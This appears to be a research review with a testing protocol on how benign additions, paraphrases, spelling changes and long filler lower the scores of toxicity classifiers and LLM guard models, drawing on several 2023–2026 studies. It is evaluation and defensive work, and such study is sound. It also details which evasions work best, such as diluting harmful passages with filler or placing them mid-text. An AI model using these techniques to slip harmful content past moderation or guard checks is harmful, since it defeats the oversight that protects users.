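| Score | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Change from previous score | | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.35 | +0.15 |
| Flagged | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The score falls by 0.35 from first to last. It differs most from the first score after three sentences, by 0.50, and this is the figure to compare with the tolerance for invariance.

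A reversal is a step that goes against the net change. Two of the four steps here are rises, so there are two reversals, and the response is not one-directional. In a series that falls overall, the largest rebound is the biggest rise from any score to any later one, which here is 0.15 (from 0.40 to 0.55). Counting reversals alone can mislead because a rise of 0.05 may be noise, and so can looking only at the largest single rise, because three consecutive rises of 0.05 add up to a rebound of 0.15.

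The score crosses the threshold twice, first down and then up. A tester who compared only the first and last labels would miss both flips, because the comment is flagged each time.

With many texts, the tester can calculate a flip rate for each direction. Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 300 abusive comments as unsafe. After the tester adds one harmless sentence to each comment, 40 flip to safe and 15 flip to unsafe. The flip rate to safe is 40 of the 200 flagged comments, or 20%, and the flip rate to unsafe is 15 of the 100 unflagged comments, or 15%. The combined rate, 55 of 300 or about 18%, does not show how many comments flipped in each direction.

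Flip rates from different studies may not be comparable. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, count a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different label. On that definition, trying more edits raises the rate. If each edit had an independent 5% chance of causing a flip, ten edits would produce at least one flip for about 40% of texts. Pinneri and Louizos also point out that a model can achieve a low flip rate just by tending to label everything safe.

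A test of rank preservation makes the same addition to two texts and checks whether their scores stay in the same order. The comment in the table scores 0.90 alone and 0.70 with the first harmless sentence added. If a second comment scores 0.80 alone and 0.74 with that sentence added, the order reverses. The measure is the share of pairs that keep their order, excluding pairs whose original scores were too close to tell apart. Even if every pair keeps its order, many comments can still fall below a fixed threshold.

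### A protocol

1. Choose the original texts by human label, without looking at their scores, and fix the tolerance before scoring anything. This avoids the selection problem in MTTM.

2. Record the model version and the date. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) lists the interface version for each of the five commercial services it compares. An interface version may not identify the model behind it, as with Perspective, so the date matters as well. For a guard model, record the policy and settings too.

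3. Submit each original text several times without changing it. The spread of the scores is the noise level, and a smaller change after an edit is not evidence of anything. OpenAI describes its moderation outputs as "nearly deterministic", according to *Digital Guardians* (2025), which still leaves something to measure. General-purpose language models can vary much more. Cho and colleagues took every test that had failed once and ran it nine more times. Only 28% failed all ten times, and 62% failed more than half the time. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. But nearly four in ten of the original failures occurred in half the runs or fewer, and a tester who ran each test once would have counted them all.

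4. Score each addition alone. If the classifier gives "The trains are running late today" a score of 0.40, it is reacting to something in the sentence itself, and a rise in the combined score may have nothing to do with the insult.

5. Draw many additions at random from a large pool, and report the results for all of them. Picking the most dramatic one exaggerates the effect. If fifty additions did nothing, and random variation had a standard deviation of 0.03, the largest fall among them would still typically be about 0.07.

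6. Put the additions at the start, in the middle and at the end, in several lengths, and keep every intermediate score. Check the total length against any limit on input, because a long addition at the start could push the insult out of the part that the model scores. Repeating the original passage until the text is equally long helps to separate the effect of length from that of harmless content.

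7. Have people relabel the combined texts without seeing the scores or the originals. If there are too many, take a random sample that includes texts whose scores did not move. Checking only the apparent violations would miss cases in which the addition changed the meaning and the score should have changed with it.

### Testing the direction of flips

In the example with 300 comments, 40 flipped to safe and 15 to unsafe. McNemar's test checks whether an imbalance like this could easily be chance. It ignores the 245 comments that kept their label. If the addition did not favour either direction, each of the 55 flips would be like a coin toss, and about 27 or 28 would go each way. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

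(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

If the addition made comments neither more nor less likely to be flagged overall, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 11.4 less than once in a thousand times. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the addition makes this classifier flag fewer comments.

This calculation assumes the flips are independent, so each comment should count only once. Testing thirty additions on each of ten comments would also give 300 results, but one unusual comment could account for most of the flips. The statistic also does not measure the size of the effect. Among 300 comments, the number flagged falls from 200 to 175, a drop of about 8 percentage points. The same 55 flips among 30,000 comments would still give a statistic of 11.4, but the drop would be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

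A result near zero does not establish invariance either. If 30 comments flipped to safe and 30 to unsafe, the statistic would be zero even though a harmless sentence had changed the label of one comment in five.

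## What short harmless additions do to scores

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, found that adding innocuous words to hateful text made six of seven hate speech classifiers less accurate. Their results cover whole test sets, so they don't show how any one text's score changed. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) recorded the scores of individual texts in *No offence, Bert*.

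They started with the phrase "I hate you", added harmless words one at a time, and recorded each classifier's score after every word up to the ninth. When a classifier scored the phrase below 0.5, they switched to a version that ended with an insult. Their main English results are 14 series of scores from twelve publicly downloadable classifiers. Two of the classifiers appear twice, apparently once with each phrase.

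All 14 series end lower than they began, but they take very different routes. Here are five of them:

| Words added | BERT | XLM-RoBERTa | HateBERT (ToxiGen) | RoBERTa (Facebook) | Multilingual MuRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
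| 5 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

BERT's score falls at every step as harmless words are added. The multilingual model MuRIL's score drops from 0.74 to 0.01 over the first three words, then climbs to 0.44 over the next three. A tester who stopped after three words would report a fall of 0.73, while one who stopped after six would report 0.30.

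The score from Facebook's RoBERTa doesn't visibly change over the first seven added words. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the phrase with seven added words, passes it with eight, and flags it again with nine, when the score is back up to 0.59. Berezin and colleagues write that nine words were enough to flip almost every model. They name two exceptions, but their table shows that this model is a third.

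Only three of the 14 series never rise. In five, the largest rebound is more than 0.10, and in the other six it is 0.07 or less. Most of these scores have only two decimals, which may hide smaller rises. Eleven series in other languages have three decimals. All of them end lower than they began, but each rises at least once along the way, with largest rebounds between 0.002 and 0.317. The paper's tables disagree about the language of two of these series, so they can't be used to compare languages.

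Random variation probably didn't cause the reversals, because a downloaded classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time. The two series from a single-language version of MuRIL are further evidence against it. One starts at 0.13 and the other at 0.96, yet each rises only once, by 0.02, at the sixth word. If the researchers added the same words in the same order, which they don't say, then that word raised the score after both phrases.

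### OpenAI and Perspective

Berezin and colleagues also tested Perspective and the "stable" and "latest" versions of OpenAI's text moderation model. The published table leaves out the scores for the phrase alone and for the phrase with two to nine added words.

| Words added | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stable | 0.643 | 0.421 | 0.381 | 0.427 | 0.453 | 0.426 | 0.362 | 0.265 |
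| OpenAI latest | 0.946 | 0.847 | 0.705 | 0.740 | 0.761 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.716 |
| Perspective | 0.899 | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

Between ten and sixteen words, the stable model's score falls from 0.421 to 0.265, although it rises on two of the six steps. The latest model's score falls from 0.847 to 0.716, even though it rises on four of the six steps, because two large falls of 0.142 and 0.096 outweigh four small rises that total 0.107. Counting only the direction of each step would therefore suggest that harmless words tend to raise this model's score.

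Perspective is the steadiest of the three, with scores that stay near 0.85. Its score is still 0.053 lower after ten words than after one, which would exceed a tolerance of 0.03.

In another test, the researchers added foreign words to an English phrase. One French word raised the latest model's score from 0.872 to 0.931, and one German word raised it to 0.981. On the same company's stable model, single words from the same languages lowered the score from 0.888 to 0.793 and 0.848. After nine words, all four scores had fallen to between 0.283 and 0.579, so whether the first word raised or lowered the score did not reliably predict the total change.

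### Why the series don't give a typical effect

All of the English series begin with one of two very short phrases. After nine additions, "I hate you" makes up only a quarter of the words, so part of the fall may be dilution, in which a classifier responds less strongly because the harmful part is a smaller share of the text. Scores for ordinary comments, which are longer, may respond differently, as Berezin and colleagues' own data suggest. They ran a classifier on a standard collection of toxic comments and measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. Adding 50 words reduced F1 for toxic comments only from 0.80 to 0.79, although adding fifteen whole sentences reduced it to 0.44. A steep fall on a three-word phrase is therefore weak evidence of how often real comments would lose their flag.

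The researchers also report only one sequence of words for each series. Telling whether multilingual MuRIL's climb back to 0.44 is common or specific to those three words would require repeated draws from a pool of harmless words. They didn't ask people to relabel the lengthened phrases either. Most readers would probably still see hostility in "I hate you" followed by nine unrelated words, but some might take it for a joke or a malfunction.

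The commercial results are also old. OpenAI has since retired both models tested, and nobody can confirm which version of Perspective produced the steady score of 0.85.

An anecdote in the developers' forum thread *Something wrong in text moderation API* suggests that changing only the end of a text can change its score a lot. A user submitted another participant's reply to OpenAI's service, which scored it 0.082 for sexual content. Without its last six words, the reply scored 0.646 and the service flagged it. Adding one neutral noun to the shortened version raised the score to 0.912. Another neutral ending gave a score of 0.082, but the post compares this with 0.937, which is a score for a different category. The user suspected that the score depended heavily on the model's internal state at the end of the text.

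This evidence comes from one user testing one text, with no repeated runs. The post doesn't include a date or model name, though the model seems to be an older one. If the reply was an ordinary remark about software, then 0.082 was about right and the high scores were wrong. Harmless endings would then have corrected the error in one case and made it worse in the other.

### Small edits in the 2025 audits

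Three 2025 audits of commercial systems used far more texts than Berezin and colleagues did. None added harmless words to a harmful text step by step, but they tested other small edits.

*Lost in Moderation* took sentences that mentioned a marginalized group, replaced the word for that group with the word for the corresponding majority group, and compared the scores from five services. It used 25,738 sentence pairs built from templates and 9,190 based on real posts, and ran the tests twice in 2024 with consistent results. For most groups, the sentence about the minority scored higher, though words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than the majority term. The average gap was 0.24 for "gay" and related terms, but only 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall.

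The gaps were mostly larger on harmless sentences than on hateful ones. The researchers attribute this to the fact that scores can't go above 1, so an identity term can't raise the score much if the rest of the sentence has already pushed it close to 1. The test is also most convincing on harmless sentences, because swapping the target of a hateful sentence can change how harmful it is.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested OpenAI, Perspective, Google Cloud and Clarifai with a threshold of 0.5. Translating one sentence of a comment into German and back left most labels unchanged. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 Turbo changed many more labels. Only 35% of the political Reddit comments that OpenAI's model had labelled unsafe kept that label. Perspective and Clarifai also changed most of their unsafe labels to safe.

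Some of those changes were correct. The researchers checked 100 paraphrases of harmful Reddit comments by hand and judged that 16 had become harmless. If that share applied to the comments OpenAI had flagged, an accurate classifier would have kept 84% of its unsafe labels, so comments becoming harmless would explain only a small part of the drop to 35%. As with MTTM, starting from comments that the model has already flagged exaggerates the effect. The paper's formal measure of robustness can instead understate it, because it compares the average labels before and after the edit, and flips in opposite directions cancel out. A classifier could change half its labels and still score zero, the same as one that changed none.

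The other audit covers AutoMod, the tool that holds back chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod returns a decision and no score. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent messages to private test channels in December 2024 and January 2025. AutoMod flagged all 50 sentences that contained offensive fragments, but when the researchers made six kinds of small spelling change, the share flagged fell to between 0% and 42%, depending on the change. The spelling wasn't the only difference, because a language model wrote a new sentence around each altered fragment. The change that gave 0% also made the words hard to recognise, so a person might have missed some of them too.

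Shukla and colleagues then took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced neutral group names with slurs. AutoMod flagged every edited message. Slurs make a message worse, so the score should rise, but these messages were already hateful without them. The researchers also had GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences around 20 sensitive fragments. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

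AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether they were sent on their own or interleaved with 100 harmless messages, so it seems to assess each message separately.

### OpenAI's current model

The best recent evidence on omni-moderation comes from *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026), a paper about pronunciation. It ran the model on 18,373 informal sentences, in languages including English, Korean and Vietnamese, before and after standardizing their spelling. The flag changed on 385 sentences (2.10%), and the share flagged rose from 7.02% to 7.63%.

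The 2.10% figure understates how unstable the model was on the sentences that matter most, because nearly all of the corpus was harmless. The two shares correspond to about 1,290 flagged sentences before the change and 1,401 after, a net gain of 111. Since 385 sentences flipped, about 248 must have gained a flag and 137 lost one. Roughly 11% of the originally flagged sentences therefore lost their flag because of a change in spelling, while about 1.5% of the others gained one. McNemar's statistic is 111² / 385, or 32, so the net increase in flags is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper reports no new human labels for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the gained flags were correct.

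*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* finds that omni-moderation resists most kinds of deliberately chosen edits better than its predecessor did, but that even the least effective kind changed its label in most cases. Neither paper measured how omni-moderation's score moves as harmless words are added to a harmful text, so we can't tell from them whether the zigzags of 2023 remain.

### Learned word associations

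Training rewards a classifier for using anything that helps predict the labels. The classifier can reduce its average error by treating a word that appears mostly in harmless comments as a sign of harmlessness, and a word that appears mostly in abusive comments as a sign of abuse, even if the word itself is neutral. When harmless words are added one at a time, the score can therefore fall after one word and rise after the next.

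For many tasks this is sensible, because the more words about football a text contains, the more likely it is to be about football. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that hate speech is different, because adding hateful words to an ordinary text makes it hateful, while adding ordinary words to a hateful text may not change it at all. Standard training does not account for this asymmetry.

The same association can have a large or an invisible effect, depending on the starting score. Classifiers generally work internally with log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and then convert them to a score. Suppose a word lowers the log-odds by 2. A score of 0.50 falls to 0.12 and a score of 0.95 falls to 0.72, but a score of 0.9999 falls only to 0.9993, which still rounds to 1.00. The seven flat steps in Facebook's RoBERTa could therefore hide a steady decline. Such a decline doesn't explain the eighth step,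 where the log-odds must have dropped by more than 8 at once, or the ninth, where they rose again by almost 4. Jumps of that size are unlikely to come from fixed associations, one per word. These networks process words in combination, and the effect of a word can depend on everything before it.

Berezin and colleagues' series are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because the researchers didn't add other material of the same length to the same phrases. They would have needed that comparison to separate the effect of a word's associations from the effect of extra length.

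Gröndahl and colleagues come closer to showing that word associations cause the shifts, because harmless additions barely affected one of their classifiers, unlike the others. It sorted texts into three classes: hateful, offensive and neither. About 77% of its training examples were offensive, so a hateful text was most likely to be misclassified as offensive. Everyday words rarely suggest offensive speech, and adding them left the classifier's performance on hate almost unchanged. This is expected if associations cause the shifts, but the researchers offered that explanation after seeing the result, and the classifier differed from most of the others in design as well as in training data.

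One of their classifiers also learned an association that had nothing to do with meaning. It replaced every word outside its vocabulary with the same placeholder, and had learned to connect that placeholder with harmless text. It correctly labelled 89% of a set of offensive but non-hateful tweets as non-hateful, far more than the other classifiers did. This was because its vocabulary was small, and on average more than 40% of the words in each tweet were missing from it.

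Changing a single word in a sentence directly tests how that word affects the score. When Gröndahl and colleagues inserted a swear word into "You are great", Perspective's toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. Part of that rise may be justified, since toxicity includes rudeness. The identity swaps in *Lost in Moderation* are a clearer test, because naming a different group in a harmless sentence shouldn't change the score.

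The same audit estimated how much each word contributed to wrong decisions by hiding words in many combinations and rescoring the rest. Words such as "lucky" and "health" helped lower the scores of hateful sentences that the services missed. Two of the researchers also read a sample of missed sentences and attributed between 4% and 9% of each service's misses to positive terms, and far more to hate that was only implied. They analysed only the errors, so these shares don't show how often the same words appeared in hateful sentences that the services caught.

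Experiments like these show that adding a word changes the score, but not where the classifier learned to respond to it. The usual explanation, given in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), is that hate speech often mentions protected groups, so classifiers learn to treat such mentions as a warning sign. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it for commercial services, whose providers don't publish their training data. Comparing groups of comments gives even weaker evidence. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) counts how often GPT-4o wrongly flags benign comments with and without offensive terms, but the two groups may differ in many other ways.

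With an open model, researchers can check whether a word pattern goes with a label in the training data and whether the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) finds such patterns, edits them out of a text while keeping its meaning, and measures how far the model's probability for that label falls. In the main test, models judged whether one sentence contradicts another. The odds of a contradiction label in the training data were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" was present, but that alone does not show that a model uses the word. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical checks, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same examples. In a test on sentiment, none of the patterns mattered. Adding a harmless word that is rare in abusive comments therefore may not lower a particular classifier's score.

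## What long harmless surroundings do to scores

Guard models often have to judge a short request inside a much longer text. Some chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and pastes them in front of the user's question. A guard model that checks the result has to find the question among pages of reference material. She et al. measured how often that material changes the guard model's label.

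### Adding encyclopedia passages

They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public collections and retrieved the five best-matching English Wikipedia passages for each. Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 160 words. Five guard models labelled every query with and without its passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general-purpose OpenAI models that the team had instructed to act as guards.

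On average, 10.9% of the labels flipped, with a range from 3% to 24%. Every query was harmful, so the 72% of flips that went to "safe" undid correct decisions. The share of harmful queries that the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points on average, and about half of that rise came from Llama Guard 4. Its labels flipped in 24% of cases, nine times out of ten to "safe", which raised its share of missed queries by about 19 points.

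The team also tested how guards judge responses. Eight language models answered the queries with the passages supplied, producing 54,179 responses. Each guard labelled each response twice, once with the bare query and once with the query and its passages. On average, 8.4% of labels flipped, with individual guards ranging from 5% to 15%. The team checked a sample of 150 flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong, but the guards differed a lot. Only 10 of Llama Guard 3's 30 sampled flips went from right to wrong, compared with 24 of Llama Guard 4's. After the team added 50 flips from responses to harmless queries, 46.5% of the sample had gone from "safe" to "unsafe", so the passages moved response labels in both directions about equally often.

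A guard that is steady on queries may not be steady on responses. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate on queries and the highest on responses. Flip rates also depended on which model had written the response. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 had their lowest flip rates on responses from Google's Gemma, while GPT-oss-20B had its highest on those responses.

The team also tested 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, taken from collections designed to catch overcautious models, and about 14% of the labels changed. Two thirds of these changes corrected a false alarm. The passages seem to push labels towards "safe" whether or not the query is harmful. Raising the threshold would also do this, but it can only remove flags, and about three in ten label changes on harmful queries added one. The passages therefore did more than lower every score.

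Neither remedy the team tried helped much. Allowing GPT-oss-120B to reason at length lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on responses, but GPT-oss-20B ran out of room while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore any retrieved documents lowered the flip rate on responses for all five models and on queries for three. However, for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining query flips were for the worse.

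### Why one passage did most of the damage

She et al. repeated the test with one, three, five, eight and ten passages. Most of the flips already occurred with one passage. On responses, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other models' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. They conclude that text length is unlikely to be the main cause of the flips.

One likely reason is that the first passage reduces the query's share of the text the most. A 15-word query is all of the text on its own, but only about 9% of it after one 160-word passage is added. Adding nine more passages can reduce that share by less than 9 percentage points.

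Adding the first passage also added a template, which consisted of an instruction to answer using the documents, a heading for the documents, and the word "Question" before the query. The team did not test the template without passages, so it is unknown how many of the early flips the template caused.

The flip rate doesn't show which way the verdicts changed. With one passage, 55.1% of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful queries went to "safe", so gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving a net loss of about 10 flags per 100 flips. With ten passages, 94.7% went to "safe", and the net loss grew to about 89. Llama Guard 3's net loss was almost zero with one passage and about 50 flags per 100 flips with ten. One passage was enough to make both guards unstable, but they missed many more harmful queries only when more passages were added.

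The relevance of the passages made a modest difference. Substituting random Wikipedia passages for relevant ones reduced flips on responses for four of the five guards, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. On queries, it reduced flips for three guards and increased them for the other two, including Llama Guard 4. Searching for passages by meaning instead of keywords lowered flip rates on queries for every guard, but many flips remained.

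### From 256 words to 32,768

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) included texts much longer than ten short passages, which fill only a few pages. They took labelled queries and responses from 17 public collections and placed each one in neutral Wikipedia text, bringing the total to one of eight lengths between 256 and 32,768 words. The labelled passage went at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Each length had 2,200 unsafe texts and 1,600 safe ones.

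The researchers checked every piece of filler with several guard models and dropped any that at least one flagged, to keep out harmful material. This also selects for text that guard models score as especially safe, which might shift a verdict towards "safe" more than ordinary prose would.

They tested 13 guard models, two of which they scored under both a strict and a loose rule, giving 15 rows of results. Recall of unsafe text, the share of it that the guards labelled unsafe, fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768, averaged over the 13 models with the strict rule where there was a choice. Here are seven of the rows, in per cent:

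| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.0 | 69.1 | 36.9 | 14.1 | 16.9 |
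| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Recall rises between some lengths in Chen and colleagues' table, although they write that it decreases monotonically across all 15 rows. Nemotron Guard V2 regained 8 points between 4,096 and 32,768 words, far more than chance would produce with this many texts. Nemotron Guard V3 regained almost 3 points at the last step. Llama Guard 4's recovery amounts to seven texts out of 2,200, which could easily be noise. The table covers only five of the eight lengths, so there could be other reversals at the lengths in between.

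Average recall of safe text hardly changed as the filler grew, because most guards improved while a few got worse. Those that improved were labelling nearly everything safe, and the others had stopped giving readable answers. At the longest length, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs and 36.0% of Nemotron Guard V3's matched neither label, and the researchers counted each of these as an error. An operator whose software holds back any text without a readable verdict would therefore miss fewer harmful texts than these figures suggest.

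The position of the harmful passage mattered more in longer texts. In 256-word prompts, recall was 6.7 points higher when the passage was at the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. The difference grew to 30.9 points in 16,384-word prompts.

### Dilution or length

Adding filler dilutes the harmful passage and lengthens the text, and either change could lower recall. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the required length.

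With repetition, recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a drop of 17.9 points, compared with 50.9 points for neutral filler. The researchers conclude that dilution is the main cause. That seems broadly right, but the exact split between dilution and length is less certain, because repetition does more than hold the threat's share of the text constant. It also gives a guard hundreds more chances to detect a threat it missed the first time, which could hide some of the effect of length. Later, the researchers write as if repetition caused no drop in recall, which contradicts the average they report.

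Research on other tasks suggests that length alone can reduce a model's performance. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of this text, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Performance also dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. The effect varied widely between models. With about 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's score on the multiple-choice problems fell by 1 point and Claude 3.5's fell by 67.6. The tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and coding, so they don't measure the size of any effect on moderation scores.

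A separate experiment supports the role of dilution. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small general-purpose models a numbered list of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, for totals of 20 to 200. Both recall and precision fell. The models still listed about as many sentences as were actually harmful, but more of the listed sentences were the wrong ones. A guard that only has to label the whole text "unsafe" might cope better, since it doesn't have to identify the harmful sentences. The lists also grew longer as they became more diluted, so this design does not separate the effects of length and dilution either.

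The kind of filler matters as well as the amount. Chen and colleagues placed the same set of passages in chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia text, and tested six guards. At 256 words, average recall was 83.7% in code but 68.7% in conversations. Neither length nor the passage's share of the text can explain this gap, since both were the same in each setting. The 15-point figure is a rough estimate, because there were only about 50 unsafe passages at each length. At 32,768 words, recall was down to 49.0% in code and 27.3% in conversations.

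### What an average hides

The average score can fall smoothly even when individual scores do not. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about statistical models in general and recommends plotting a separate curve for each case. Here is an invented example with three harmful texts.

| Total words | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
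| Text A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Text B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Text C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Each text's score rises at least once, but the average falls at every step because the rises happen at different lengths and larger falls in other texts outweigh them. With a threshold of 0.5, Text A loses its flag, regains it and loses it again, but the share of texts flagged never rises.

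Chen and colleagues seem to have drawn new passages for each length, so we can't tell from their data whether individual texts behave like this. A study by She and colleagues did follow the same texts. GPT-oss-20B's flip rate on responses dropped slightly when the number of passages rose from eight to ten. A flip means that the label differs from the one given with the bare query, so the rate can only drop if some responses return to their original label. The zigzags that Berezin and colleagues recorded with a few added words may therefore continue in longer texts.

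### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues looked inside six of the guards for the cause of the missed detections. They propose a chain with three links.

To produce its verdict, a language model uses attention, which combines information from all the preceding tokens and gives each one a weight. Under the softmax formula, a token *i* with relevance value *z*ᵢ has a weight of exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens, so the weights add up to one. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens, and exp(*z*) is 20 for each of them and 1 for each token of filler. With 300 tokens of filler, the passage gets 1,000 / 1,300 of the weight, or 77%. With 40,000 tokens of filler, it gets 1,000 / 41,000, or about 2.4%, although the passage is as relevant as before.

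This follows from the formula and isn't specific to guards. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that attention of this kind must spread out as the number of items grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes models' failure to find the right document among very many to the same spreading. In the six guards, the weight on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words. That fall is modest for a 128-fold increase in length, so the guards were still singling out the passage to a considerable extent.

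Before choosing a word, the model gives each candidate a number called a logit. The researchers subtracted the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe" to get a margin, *m*. Software commonly reports a moderation score computed from these two logits, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*)). A margin of 1.5 gives a score of 0.82, a margin of 0.5 gives 0.62, and a margin of −0.5 gives 0.38. Between the shortest and longest texts, the average margin on unsafe texts shrank in all six guards, and in several it often dropped below zero. This is the most direct evidence in either study that scores fall, since the other results only count labels.

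**The decision.** When the margin is below zero, the model prefers "safe" and misses the harm.

With repetition, by contrast, the weight on the unsafe passage was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the margins mostly held steady or rose a little. This fits the proposed chain, but another process must explain the 17.9 points of recall that the full set of guards lost with repetition.

To test whether attention, margin and recall move together, the researchers averaged each measure for each of the six guards at each of the eight lengths. After they adjusted for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. A high correlation between margin and recall is almost guaranteed, because the sign of the margin largely determines the label. The other two correlations could reflect differences between guards.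 A better-trained guard might both attend more to harmful passages and have larger margins, without one causing the other. The 48 data points also come from only six guards. The researchers say that this evidence does not strictly establish causality.

Their interventions are stronger evidence, because they change one thing and observe the result. In texts of 8,192 words or more, the six guards caught 47.8% of the unsafe passages. When the researchers hid all the filler and left the passage visible, recall rose to 70.2%. When they showed the guards an equal amount of random filler instead of the passage, it fell to 24.0%. So the filler was suppressing detections that the guards could otherwise make. This doesn't prove that it did so by diluting attention, because hiding the filler also removes any effect of its content. The guards also called almost a quarter of the texts unsafe without seeing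 the harmful passage, so some of their detections in the full texts may not have depended on it.

The other intervention acts on attention directly. A language model computes its attention weights in many parallel units called heads, a few of which respond especially strongly to harmful passages. The researchers selected 5% of the heads and multiplied the weight they gave to the unsafe passage by 2, 4 and 8, which raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads made almost no difference, but that comparison is weaker than it seems because a tiny weight multiplied by 8 is still tiny. Because recall rose steadily, attention in the selected heads must affect the verdict. But 6.4 points is less than a third of the 22.4 that the guards regained when the filler was removed, so most of the effect must involve other heads or another mechanism.

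That experiment requires someone to mark the harmful passage, so for practical use the researchers instead made the selected heads focus more sharply on whatever they already weighted most. On held-out texts, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 64.9 to 76.4, but false alarms on safe texts rose from 16.9% to 21.9%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from labelling more texts unsafe. Their other remedy, checking the text in separate pieces, directly increases the harmful passage's share of the text being checked.

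### Do the studies disagree about length?

She et al. found that adding passages beyond the first made little difference, while Chen et al. found that recall kept falling over thousands of words. This is partly because the studies covered different ranges of length. She et al.'s ten passages of about 160 words come to around 1,600 words, a twentieth of the length of Chen et al.'s longest texts. The studies also used different baselines. She et al. started from the bare query, so their first comparison measures the effect of adding any other text at all. Chen et al.'s shortest texts already had 256 words, most of them filler if the harmful passage was short.

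But the results still look different where the length ranges overlap. Llama Guard 3's recall dropped from 66.1% to 37.7% between 256 and 1,024 words, while its flip rate on retrieved passages barely changed over a similar range. The direction of its flips explains some of this, since the flip rate can stay constant while the net loss of flags grows. Position may explain more, because the retrieval template always put the query at the end, under its own label, while the other study put many of its harmful passages in the middle, where guards detect them least reliably. The two studies also used different harmful texts.

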